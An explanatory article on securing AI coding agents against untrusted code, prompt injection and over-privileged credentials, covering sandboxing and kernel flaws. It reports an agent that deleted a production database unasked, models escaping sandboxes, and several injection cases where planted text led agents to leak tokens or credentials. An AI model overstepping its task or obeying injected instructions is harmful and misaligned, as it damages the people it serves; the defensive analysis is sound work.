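# Untrusted code, prompt injection and over-privileged identity: three threats to AI agents and the controls that address each

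## How an agent that runs code works, and where the three threats enter

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. Agents now do a good deal of everyday software work. On GitHub, where many developers store and discuss their code, they sort bug reports, review changes that contributors propose, run test suites and write changes themselves. For this work, they need access to text that other people wrote, permission to run programs, and credentials for other systems.

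Each of those needs brings its own threat. A program that the agent runs may attack the machine it runs on. Text that the agent reads may redirect it. A credential may allow far more than the task requires, so that a small error or attack has large consequences. The controls for these threats act at different points in the loop, and a control at one point often has no effect at another. A company can run every program in a well-built virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and still lose its source code because of an instruction in one comment on a bug report.

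### Once round the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the loop inside Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the developer's own computer. Most of the agent is the harness, the ordinary software around the model. When the developer types a request, the harness builds a prompt from it, adding standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may call, and a note on the current folder. It then sends the prompt to the model, which replies with text. The model doesn't run commands or open files itself. Its reply is either a final answer, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as the shell tool with a command that prints a file.

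The harness then carries out the call. Codex's shell tool starts a new program on the computer. Other tools send a request to an outside service such as GitHub. The harness appends the result, such as a file, a test log or a web page, to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

Two details of this design matter for security. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so a sentence from a test log read on the third pass is still in the model's input on the thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space. The Codex sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only Codex's built-in shell tool. Other tools, which typically connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common standard for plugging services into agents), have to supply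 their own restrictions, so some of an agent's tools may be sandboxed while others are not.

### Processes, the kernel and credentials

Once the harness starts a program, the operating system runs it as a process. The process can compute freely in its own memory, but it must make a system call to access the disk, the network or another process. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system and the only part with full control of the hardware. The kernel checks the permissions of the account the process runs under, then either carries out the request or returns an error. For example, a test suite makes system calls to open a file, start a helper program and connect to a server.

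The kernel's check follows fixed rules. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the model, which can give different answers to the same prompt. They point out that a guard that refuses correctly 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit. A kernel enforces its rules every time unless it has a bug, which may let a process bypass them and take over the machine. But the rules don't take purpose into account, so a process may read any file its account may read, no matter who prompted it to.

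When a tool call leaves the machine, it faces a different check. The outside service requires a credential, such as a password, a key, or a token, which is a string that stands for an account and a set of permissions. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so the service grants whatever the token permits and cannot distinguish between the developer, the developer's agent and a thief. Coding agents tend to accumulate credentials. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes a search by the security firm Apiiro, which found 2,539 secrets, including service tokens, database passwords, cloud keys and server logins, in public copies of one settings file that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes. Developers had told the harness not to ask again about a command, and the harness had saved the command with the secret inside it.

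In one pass of the loop, the model picks an action, the kernel allows or denies each system call, and the outside service accepts or rejects the credential. Each of the three threats exploits a different one of these decisions.

### An agent that reviews pull requests

Suppose a company keeps its code in repositories, each holding one project and its history. In one private repository, an agent reviews pull requests, which are changes that contributors propose to the project. For each one, the agent reads the description and the changed files, runs the project's tests, and posts a comment with its findings. The tests run as ordinary processes on a company server, and those processes can read the agent's token. The token is valid for 90 days, and anyone holding it can read code, write code and write comments in 40 repositories. The network is open, so any process on the server can connect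 to any address.

The review needs two permissions (read code, write comments) in one repository. The token grants three permissions in each of 40 repositories, or 120 in total, so the review does not need 118 of them. If the review takes ten minutes, the token stays valid for about 13,000 times that long.

Strangers cannot open pull requests in a private repository, but the pull requests opened there still bring in outside material, such as third-party packages, text pasted from a customer's bug report, a contractor's code, and occasionally changes submitted from a stolen account. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) sorts the agents on GitHub by what they read and what they can do. Its four groups are agents that triage bug reports, agents that review code, agents that run inside automatic test pipelines with a shell and often with secrets, and agents that write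 code. The example combines a reviewer with a test-pipeline agent, so it both reads and runs what contributors write.

### The three threats

| | Untrusted code | Prompt injection | Over-privileged identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker control? | A program that the agent runs | Text that the model reads | Possibly nothing |
| Which boundary fails? | The one between the process and the rest of the machine | The one between instructions and data in the model's context | The one between what the task needs and what the credential allows |
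| What does success look like? | The code takes over the host, or reads and changes things there that it should not | The agent performs an action that the attacker chose, with the agent's own permissions | A service accepts an action that lies outside the task |
| Does it need an attacker? | Usually, though faulty code can also do damage | Yes: somebody wrote the text | No |

Untrusted code is any program whose behaviour the operator has not verified, such as a downloaded package, a contributor's tests, or a script the model has just written. In the example, the tests are the obvious way in because the agent's job is to run them, so the attacker does not need to persuade the model of anything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in Claude Code, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In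 the most direct case, a developer copied a repository to review a pull request, and a settings file in it, not the model, made Claude Code run a command at startup before showing the screen that asks whether to trust the folder.

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if it arrives in the user's prompt and indirect if it arrives in other content that the agent reads. It works because the model receives instructions and data in one stream of tokens and cannot reliably tell them apart. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents. In one, from July 2026, an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project contained hidden instructions for the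 project's issue-sorting agent to copy its access token to a place from which later steps could leak it.

Such attacks were rare, with 43 found, or about one in 3.3 million items, but more than half targeted a maintainer's own triage, review or test-pipeline agent, like the one in the example. The search counted only concealed text, so the figure excludes any injection in plain sight, such as one in a title.

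An over-privileged identity is an account or credential that permits more than the current task requires. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on one GitLab issue. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but few credentials are anywhere near that narrow.

Excess permission can cause harm without any attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, identifies the agent as the one in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found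 a Railway token on the user's machine. It treated deleting a storage volume as a reasonable step, though nobody had told it to do so. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within a project, but this token covered everything in the account, and Railway's service carried out the request as it would have for any script.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. That summary is machine-written, and its claim of data loss seems to conflict with Abdelwahab, who writes that Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data back.

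### A test for after an incident

The three threats can look alike after an incident, because the log may record only that the agent's account did something it should not have done. Three hypothetical questions help to tell them apart.

1. Would a flawless kernel, with the code shut behind it, have prevented the harm?
2. Would a model that never obeys instructions found in data have prevented it?
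3. Would a credential limited to the task have prevented it?

A yes to question 1 points to untrusted code, a yes to question 2 to prompt injection, and a yes to question 3 to an over-privileged identity. PocketOS comes out as no, no, yes. The agent sent a valid request to an outside service, which is nothing a kernel would forbid to a program with network access. No one had planted instructions. A token without power over production volumes would have turned the mistake into an error message. (Keeping the broad token off the machine would have done so too, but that is another way of limiting which credentials the agent holds.)

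Many incidents involve more than one of the three threats. Levi, in *GitLost*, reports that researchers at Noma Security posted text in a public GitHub issue and got GitHub's own agent to pull data from private repositories of the same organisation. According to Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, the agent had read access across the organisation and posted what it found as a public comment; no one has confirmed a real attack of this kind. Either a model that ignored the planted text or a token limited to the one public repository would have prevented the leak. Text steers the agent in all eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues analyse, and in six they also find a breach of least privilege, the principle of granting only the permissions that a task needs.

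Cline, a coding agent that many developers install from npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, is harder to assess. Rizwan (2026) writes in *Post-mortem* that in December 2025 the project set up an agent to sort its GitHub issues. Anyone with an account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Its GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write to issues. But its runs shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that publishes new releases, so code running in the sorting job could tamper with the publishing job and reach its secrets.

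On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of Cline. For about eight hours, everyone who installed that version also got the AI agent OpenClaw, which its install script put on their computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Rizwan says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that no malicious code reached anyone.

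How the thief got the token is less certain than that headline suggests. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the entry to an issue with injected text in its title, while SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. If the injection account is right, the answer to question 2 is yes for the theft. The answer to question 3 is yes only if "credential" is read generously, because the sorting agent's token was already narrow and the excess access lay in a shared cache that no list of token permissions would have shown. For the people who installed the package, the answer to question 1 is yes. A script changed their machines without any injected text having to reach their agents, and a boundary around the installation would have prevented the change.

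The weak spot in question 2 is the word "data". Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a planted file of the type that developers write to instruct their coding agents. In tests by the firm Forever Security, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the malware, the file got Codex to install the attacker's package in more than 90% of attempts. Codex is supposed to follow files of this type, so "data" has to mean text from anyone without the authority to instruct the agent, whatever kind of file it comes in. Christodorescu and colleagues take a similar view. They argue that agents must follow some instructions in what they read, such as tool documentation, and that an injection differs from a useful instruction in where it came from and how far it changes the task.

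Even on that reading, question 2 doesn't detect direct injection. Anthropic reports that in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a plausible-looking prompt, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction appeared to come from the user, so even a model that ignored every instruction in data would have complied. Question 3 does detect the attack, because the pretended task didn't require cloud credentials. But an investigator who answers no to question 2 still has to find out who wrote the prompt.

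### Three threats or one attack?

One could object, based on the Cline incident, that the three threats are stages of a single attack. The attacker gets in through text, gains a foothold by running code, and uses a credential to do damage, so a defender would only need to stop one of these stages.

That describes some attacks, but each threat can also do harm without the other two. Suppose a contributor to the example repository adds a dependency, a third-party package that the project relies on, with an install script that attacks the server. When the tests install the package, the script runs, even if the model is immune to injection and the token grants only the permissions the agent needs. In the PocketOS case, excess privilege did damage with no attacker and no malicious code. For injection alone, an attacker might write in a pull request that the security team has already checked the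 change, and tell the agent to post a favourable review. If the agent obeys, it runs nothing unusual and uses only its permission to comment, but a bad change moves closer to the company's product.

The objection is partly right about over-privileged identity, which is a standing condition that does nothing until an attack or a mistake triggers it. It still belongs on the list because it needs a different remedy from the other two. Code and injected text also need different remedies, even when they arrive together. Anthropic notes that any outside resource an agent uses is both a code-execution risk and a possible carrier of injected text, and that traditional software checks, such as fixing the version and verifying the signature, cover only the code.

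### Other ways to divide the risks

Anthropic groups the risks by source. User misuse is when people direct the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness. Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. The external attackers category covers prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model. PocketOS falls under model misbehaviour. A malicious test suite and a malicious comment both fall under external attackers, although they need different controls. Excess privilege has no category of its own. It increases the blast radius, which is the most damage a failure could do, whatever caused the failure.

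The scheme shows, as a list of attacks may not, that code the model writes can be a threat even when no outsider is involved. Anthropic has seen its models get out of a sandbox to finish a task that a user had set them, so there is good reason to treat such code as untrusted.

In May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It describes five categories of risk. Privilege risks closely match over-privileged identity, and the agencies give a set of identity recommendations for them. Design and configuration risks include permissions that a system checks only once, at startup. Behaviour risks include prompt injection and models pursuing their goals in ways their developers did not foresee. Structural risks, which include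 untrusted packages, arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside components. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to work out afterwards what caused an action.

These categories suit an organisation that wants to survey everything that could go wrong, and one incident can easily fall under three of them. The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a purchasing agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, then alters contracts and approves payments. This is the "confused deputy" pattern, in which a program with authority acts for someone who lacks it.

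None of the three threats corresponds to accountability, but the three-question test depends on it. In the purchasing case, the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity. An investigator with only those logs could not answer question 2.

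## Untrusted code and isolation from the host kernel

The contributor's tests are the most visible untrusted code in the pull-request example, but the agent runs other untrusted code too. Before running the tests, it installs the project's dependencies, and many packages include scripts that run during installation. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) also lists model weights and snippets from search results. Model weights are the files that hold a trained AI model, and some execute code when a program loads them. The agent's own model also writes scripts, and often nobody reads them before they run.

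Repository settings are easier to overlook because a settings file looks like data. Claude Code lets a project define hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments. Anthropic described three pre-consent flaws, and in the most direct one the startup command was a hook. In the other two, Claude Code also parsed something from the folder too early.

Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for consent before it parses or runs a project's configuration. It advises other builders to treat opening a project, loading its settings and listening for local connections like requests from the internet. The fix doesn't protect a developer who agrees to trust a malicious folder. A sandbox that covers only the shell tool may not help either, because the harness itself starts the hook. A boundary around the whole harness would confine the hook.

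### One file request in four arrangements

If one of the contributor's tests opens a file on the company's server as it stands, the system call goes straight to the host's kernel, which checks the account's permissions and opens the file. Linux lets the operator add rules for a single process. Seccomp filters system calls by their number and simple arguments before the kernel acts on them. Landlock limits which files and folders the process may use. Bubblewrap starts a program with a reduced view of the machine, in which most folders are missing or read-only. Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux and by default allows reading, limits writing to the project folder, and blocks network access. With any of these rules, the host's kernel still checks the request and opens the file.

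A container packages a program with the files it needs. Kernel features called namespaces give it its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network. The container resembles a small separate machine, but system calls from the program inside still go to the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* notes that Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 system calls by default. Linux has more than 300. An operator can block more calls, remove administrator powers, make the container's files read-only and cap its memory.

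gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux, and according to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the documentation of a project for running agents' code in containers, it intercepts the application's system calls and handles them itself. It can answer many of them without involving the host's kernel at all. The test's file is on the host's disk, though, and gVisor treats the process that runs the test as untrusted. Ranjan (2023), in *Rootfs Overlay*, explains that this process has no direct access to the container's files, so a separate trusted process, called the gofer, handles them on its behalf.

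A microVM is a virtual machine with only the few virtual devices that a server program needs. Firecracker, made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs microVMs, and Kata Containers runs each container or group of containers inside a lightweight virtual machine. In both, the test's system call goes to the guest kernel, a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. To read from the virtual disk, the guest kernel sends a request to a monitor process on the host, which fetches the data. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes Firecracker's layers: the monitor runs as an ordinary process, relies on KVM (the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines), and is further restricted by a companion program, the jailer.

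| Arrangement | Host code that the test can reach | What must fail for an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Process with seccomp, Landlock or bubblewrap | The host kernel, apart from what the rules block | The host kernel, through any call the rules permit, or the rules themselves |
| Container | The host kernel, apart from what the container's settings block | The host kernel, or a setting such as a sensitive host folder left open to the container |
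| gVisor | The gofer and a small part of the host kernel | gVisor's kernel first, then the gofer or the host kernel |
| MicroVM | KVM and the monitor's virtual devices | KVM or the monitor; under Firecracker, a break through the monitor still has to get past the jailer |

This order is only approximate. Anthropic's guide rates gVisor and virtual machines equally, as excellent if the operator sets them up correctly, and warns that a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the code that imitates its devices. Isolation improves most between the first two arrangements and the last two, because in the first two a single flaw in the host's kernel can be enough to let code escape. One such flaw became public in April 2026.

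### Copy Fail

Linux keeps recently read files in memory, in the page cache, so that programs can read them again without waiting for the disk. A flaw called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let a process change the cached copy of a file that it had permission only to read. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) traces the flaw to a 2017 optimisation of the kernel code that encrypts data for other programs.

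Any local user could exploit Copy Fail, a Linux kernel vulnerability, without special privileges. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) adds that the exploit worked reliably, without depending on timing, and could give the user root, the administrator account with full control of the system. The kernel never wrote the altered copy of the file back to disk, so integrity checks could miss the change.

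CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026), a copy of the official record, lists kernels from version 4.14 onwards as affected, with fixes in 7.0 and in updates to seven older series, such as 6.12.85 and 6.18.22. The CERT Coordination Center gives 4.17 as the first affected version, but this looks like an error, since Stanescu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) lists Ubuntu's 4.15 kernels as affected.

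Containers didn't stop the attack because all containers on a host share its page cache, and those built from the same image also share the underlying files (Docker, 2026). A process in one container could therefore change what another container or the host read from a shared file. In a Red Hat test, a harmless change made in one container appeared in a second despite active seccomp and Landlock rules, but the same attempt failed inside a Kata virtual machine.

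At the company in the example, a contributor's test could therefore have altered a program used by later reviews or by other jobs on the same server. CERT-EU told organisations to deal first with machines like this one, namely servers that run many containers and test-pipeline machines exposed to untrusted work.

The fix existed before the public knew of the flaw, but users could not yet install it. The timeline in Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) begins on 23 March, when the finder privately reported the flaw to the kernel's developers. They added a patch to the main version of Linux on 1 April. On 29 April the finder published a working exploit, and a day later CERT-EU found no distribution with a fixed kernel package. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Red Hat released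 its first fix on 4 May.

In the meantime, operators could block AF_ALG, the kernel interface through which programs reached the faulty code. Red Hat claims in the write-up of its test that blocking it with seccomp would break the libraries behind encrypted connections. CERT-EU disagrees, at least about disabling the faulty module behind the interface. It says this leaves OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library), SSH and disk encryption working, and may affect only programs that use the interface directly. Docker's experience supports CERT-EU. Docker now blocks AF_ALG by default, and the breakage it reports had a different cause.

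The cause was a limit of seccomp filters, which can read a system call's simple arguments but cannot follow a pointer to arguments stored in the process's memory. One older call for opening network connections passes its arguments that way, so Docker's first update blocked it completely, which cut off the network for many 32-bit programs. The next update allowed the call again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems that check the request later, when the kernel is about to create the connection's endpoint, whichever call the program used.

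Blocking the interface worked as a stopgap on hosts with AppArmor or SELinux switched on. On other hosts, attackers could use the older call to get around the block, so CERT-EU was too optimistic when it wrote that a seccomp rule would effectively prevent exploitation. Disabling the faulty module also had drawbacks. Ubuntu disabled it through a package update, warned that some programs might have no substitute for it, and planned to reverse the change once fixed kernels were out. Red Hat had built the module into its kernels, so administrators had to block it with a startup setting, which Red Hat warned could cause slowdowns. For Red Hat's managed OpenShift clusters (groups of servers that run containers), *CVE-2026-31431 Mitigation for Managed OpenShift (Zero-Reboot BPF LSM DaemonSet)* offered a way to disable the component without restarting machines.

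The flaw also exists in the guest kernel of an unpatched virtual machine. The CERT Coordination Center says the damage stays inside that machine, because the hardware keeps its memory separate from the host's and the flaw gives no direct way to reach the host. gVisor should also help, because the test's request for an AF_ALG connection would go to gVisor's kernel, which is separate code from the Linux module that contained the error.

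Cohen and Fogel conclude that containers aren't security boundaries. That slightly overstates the case, since Docker's later defaults blocked Copy Fail on many unpatched hosts. But Docker wrote those defaults after the exploit was public, and an operator who runs strangers' code can't count on always reacting that quickly. By early July 2026, Ubuntu had also published notices about PinTheft, pedit COW and DirtyClone, three more Linux flaws that let local users gain privileges.

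### What the stronger barriers cost

Startup time is no longer much of a reason to avoid virtual machines. Cohen and Fogel, who work for a security vendor, give startup times for two companies that rent out sandboxes: about 90 milliseconds for a new container at Daytona and about 150 milliseconds for a Firecracker microVM at E2B. Anthropic's guide says that Firecracker can boot in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory to what the guest itself uses. A boot time of 125 milliseconds is about 0.02% of a ten-minute review.

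gVisor can save a running sandbox to disk and bring it back later, which spares an agent from installing the same packages for every task. Chen, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Blink and it's back*, measured 939 milliseconds to restore a 2 GiB sandbox from disk, and 71 milliseconds when the saved files were already in the page cache.

The slowdown while the code runs varies far more, and for gVisor it depends on the type of work. Anthropic's guide gives these approximate figures:

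| Work done under gVisor | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Pure computation | About none |
| Simple system calls | About 2 times |
| Opening and closing many files | Up to 10 to 200 times |

Pure computation makes no system calls, so gVisor has nothing to intercept. File operations have the most overhead because, in gVisor's original design, each one requires a message to the gofer and a reply, on top of the work the host's kernel would have done anyway. One large file requires a few such exchanges, while a package installation that unpacks 20,000 small files requires tens of thousands.

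Suppose the company's ten-minute review spends 590 seconds on computation and 10 seconds opening and closing files. If gVisor makes the file work 10 times slower, the review takes eleven and a half minutes. If it makes the file work 200 times slower, the review takes about 43 minutes. Two teams could therefore both measure correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about gVisor.

gVisor's developers have reduced this cost in two ways. Since 2023, gVisor has by default kept changes to the container's own files in a temporary layer in memory, so much of that work no longer needs the gofer. gVisor's *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (2023) describes a mode in which the sandbox reaches files without going through the gofer for each operation. The gain in speed comes with a change in what the operator relies on. gVisor's filters have to permit more system calls, so security depends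 more on Linux's own rules for keeping files apart.

Folders that the operator mounts from the host, often including the code repository, do not get the in-memory layer. Copying the repository into the sandbox before the tests start should avoid much of the delay, and it keeps the tests from changing the original.

gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates structural costs, which follow from the design, from implementation costs, which better code can reduce. It also gives a case in which gVisor may not be worth using at all. If a trusted database already holds the data that an attacker wants, the attacker has no need to break out of the sandbox.

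File benchmarks for gVisor need careful reading. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, a post on gVisor's user forum, Junior (2026) reports that gVisor was five to six times faster than an ordinary container in the same file test. An extra layer shouldn't make the same work faster, so the two setups were probably doing different work, for instance because one kept more of the data in memory. This single report is unverified, but it gives a team reason to time its own test suite before choosing. Most of the published figures come from companies that build, sell or use these sandboxes, and Anthropic's guide doesn't identify the machines or programs that produced its numbers.

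Despite gVisor's drawbacks, the Chinese technology company Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents, according to *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026). To reach that scale, Tencent ran more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with ordinary containers and made a series of targeted fixes, an effort few companies could repeat.

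Virtual machines can also make a product less reliable. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work, and its first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Any failure during the virtual machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine, so the agent can now respond when startup fails and help the user find the fault. Anthropic judges that this change weakens security only slightly, because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs.

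### Mounted folders and local services

A kernel boundary keeps code away from the parts of the host that the operator hasn't shared. Cohen and Fogel write that a microVM with cloud credentials mounted inside "isn't meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials". In the example, putting the tests in a microVM would protect the server, but if the company also copied the 90-day token into the microVM, the tests could read it as easily as before.

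Code can't change a read-only folder, but it can still read everything inside. Anthropic's guide lists common files where developers keep passwords and keys, some of them in project folders, and suggests copying only the source files that the task needs. Cowork offers three settings for a shared folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The software also has to find where a link leads before checking whether that location is allowed. Otherwise, code could use a link inside a permitted folder to reach a file outside it.

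Sandboxed code can also change a project's settings or build scripts in a writable shared folder, and the changed commands may run later on the host, when a developer opens the project there. An operator can reduce this risk by having the sandbox write to a separate layer and inspecting the changes before accepting them.

Local services can also undo the separation. Cowork's local MCP servers, which are tool programs on the user's computer, originally ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed to work with programs on the host, such as databases. It now treats them like any other software that a user or administrator chooses to install. When the agent calls one of these tools, the tool acts on the host with its own permissions, and the virtual machine cannot control what it does.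 The shared cache in the Cline case posed a similar problem, because even a flawless kernel boundary around the issue-sorting job would have left the cache open to tampering.

### Flaws in the hypervisor

Virtual machines also have flaws. In July 2026, researchers disclosed Januscape, a flaw in KVM on Intel and AMD processors. According to *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026), a published exploit lets code in a virtual machine crash the host, and some reports claim that another version can take over the host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* also lists escape from guest to host as a possible result. The flaw had been in Linux for 16 years, about seven years longer than Copy Fail.

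Januscape was harder to exploit than Copy Fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the attacker needs root inside the virtual machine, and the host must offer nested virtualisation, the ability to run virtual machines inside a virtual machine. Operators could protect themselves by switching nested virtualisation off until a patch arrived, but companies that run Firecracker on rented cloud machines usually need that feature unless they rent whole physical servers.

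AWS disclosed two flaws in Firecracker in early 2026. In January it reported that the jailer, the second line of defence, had an error that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. In April AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) described an error in a virtual device that could let a guest user with root privileges crash the monitor process or, under further conditions, run code on the host. Releases 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix this second flaw, according to the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards institute.

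Januscape and the April flaw both require root in the guest, which an attacker could gain through Copy Fail if the guest kernel is unpatched. Patching the guest therefore still matters, even though Copy Fail alone couldn't be used to escape it. Anthropic has planned for an agent gaining root in Cowork's virtual machine. Two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms act from outside the guest kernel and would still work.

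Anthropic also reports that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the failure was in a network proxy it had built itself. This is one company's account of its own systems, but it is consistent with the flaws described above. An attacker in an ordinary container needed only the ability to run code to exploit Copy Fail, while the escapes from virtual machines required root and usually something more.

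### Isolation and security monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs running on a computer and raises an alarm when one behaves suspiciously. When businesses evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confined the agent also kept the EDR out, so all of the agent's work appeared on the host as one opaque process.

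In the example, a monitor on the company's server might detect a test that searches for keys or starts an unfamiliar program. Once the tests run in a microVM, that monitor mainly shows the Firecracker process using processor time and memory. To address this, Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company can instead run a monitor inside each guest, but code that gains root there may be able to switch it off.

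## How prompt injection works, and why kernel isolation does not stop it

A microVM protects the company's server from the contributor's tests. But the contributor also writes the pull request's description, which the model reads as text. If a sentence in the description changes what the agent does next, no program has attacked anything. The guest kernel and the hypervisor keep working as they should while the agent does what the contributor wants.

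### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The reviewing agent's input contains the company's standing instructions, the request for a review, the description, the changed files and the test log. Any of these tokens can influence the prediction. Developers train models to follow instructions, and an instruction in the description can look just like one from the company.

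The harness puts markers around the standing instructions, the user's request and each tool result, and developers train models to give some of these parts more weight than others. But the markers are also tokens, so they only change how likely the model is to follow a given sentence. A kernel decides what a process may do by checking its own record of the account the process runs under, which the process can't alter, but there is no equivalent record for the sentences in a prompt.

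SQL injection, an attack on databases, looks like the same problem, and programmers have solved it. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor types into a query and sends it all to the database as one string. A visitor who types a piece of SQL, the language of database queries, can then add a command, and the database will run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program gives the database a query with an empty slot for the surname and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database has already parsed the query, so it can only compare the text with surnames, and a typed command returns no results because it matches no customer's name.

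In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against expecting a fix for prompt injection like the parameterised queries used against SQL injection. He explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database engine carries out instructions and stores or compares data, so a parameterised query can keep the two separate. A model only predicts the next token. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to rank instructions above data, or mark which parts are data, but in his view these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

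David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy might be a backup program that copies a protected file for a user who isn't allowed to read it. The programmer can fix it by making the program check the user's permissions first. A model can't reliably make such a check, because it chooses its actions from a single sequence that mixes the attacker's words with the company's. He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. He has little faith in filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and he advises caution about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

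By this argument, current models can't be guaranteed to resist prompt injection, but successful attacks could still become rare. David C claims only that injection "may never be totally mitigated". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI made a similar concession in December 2025. A parameterised query blocks SQL injection however many times an attacker tries, whereas a model with a low failure rate eventually fails if the attacker keeps trying.

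Injected text can also outlast the session in which it arrived. Anthropic warns that agents increasingly reload saved material when they start, such as memories of earlier sessions, project instruction files and the state of scheduled jobs. If an injection gets into any of these, the agent reads it again every time it starts. In systems with several agents, a helper agent may read a hostile page and pass the injection on in its summary, which the main agent may trust more than it would have trusted the page.

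### How far defences in the model go

For several years, developers mostly tested defences against prompt injection on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests are a poor measure of how well a defence works against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to propose better texts. The group also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

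Most of the 12 defences failed against more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, although the original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. On a standard set of agent tasks, the fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time, and contestants found another 178 attacks that worked. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step that had to come before the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not stop this, because the attacker's step looks like progress towards fulfilling that request.

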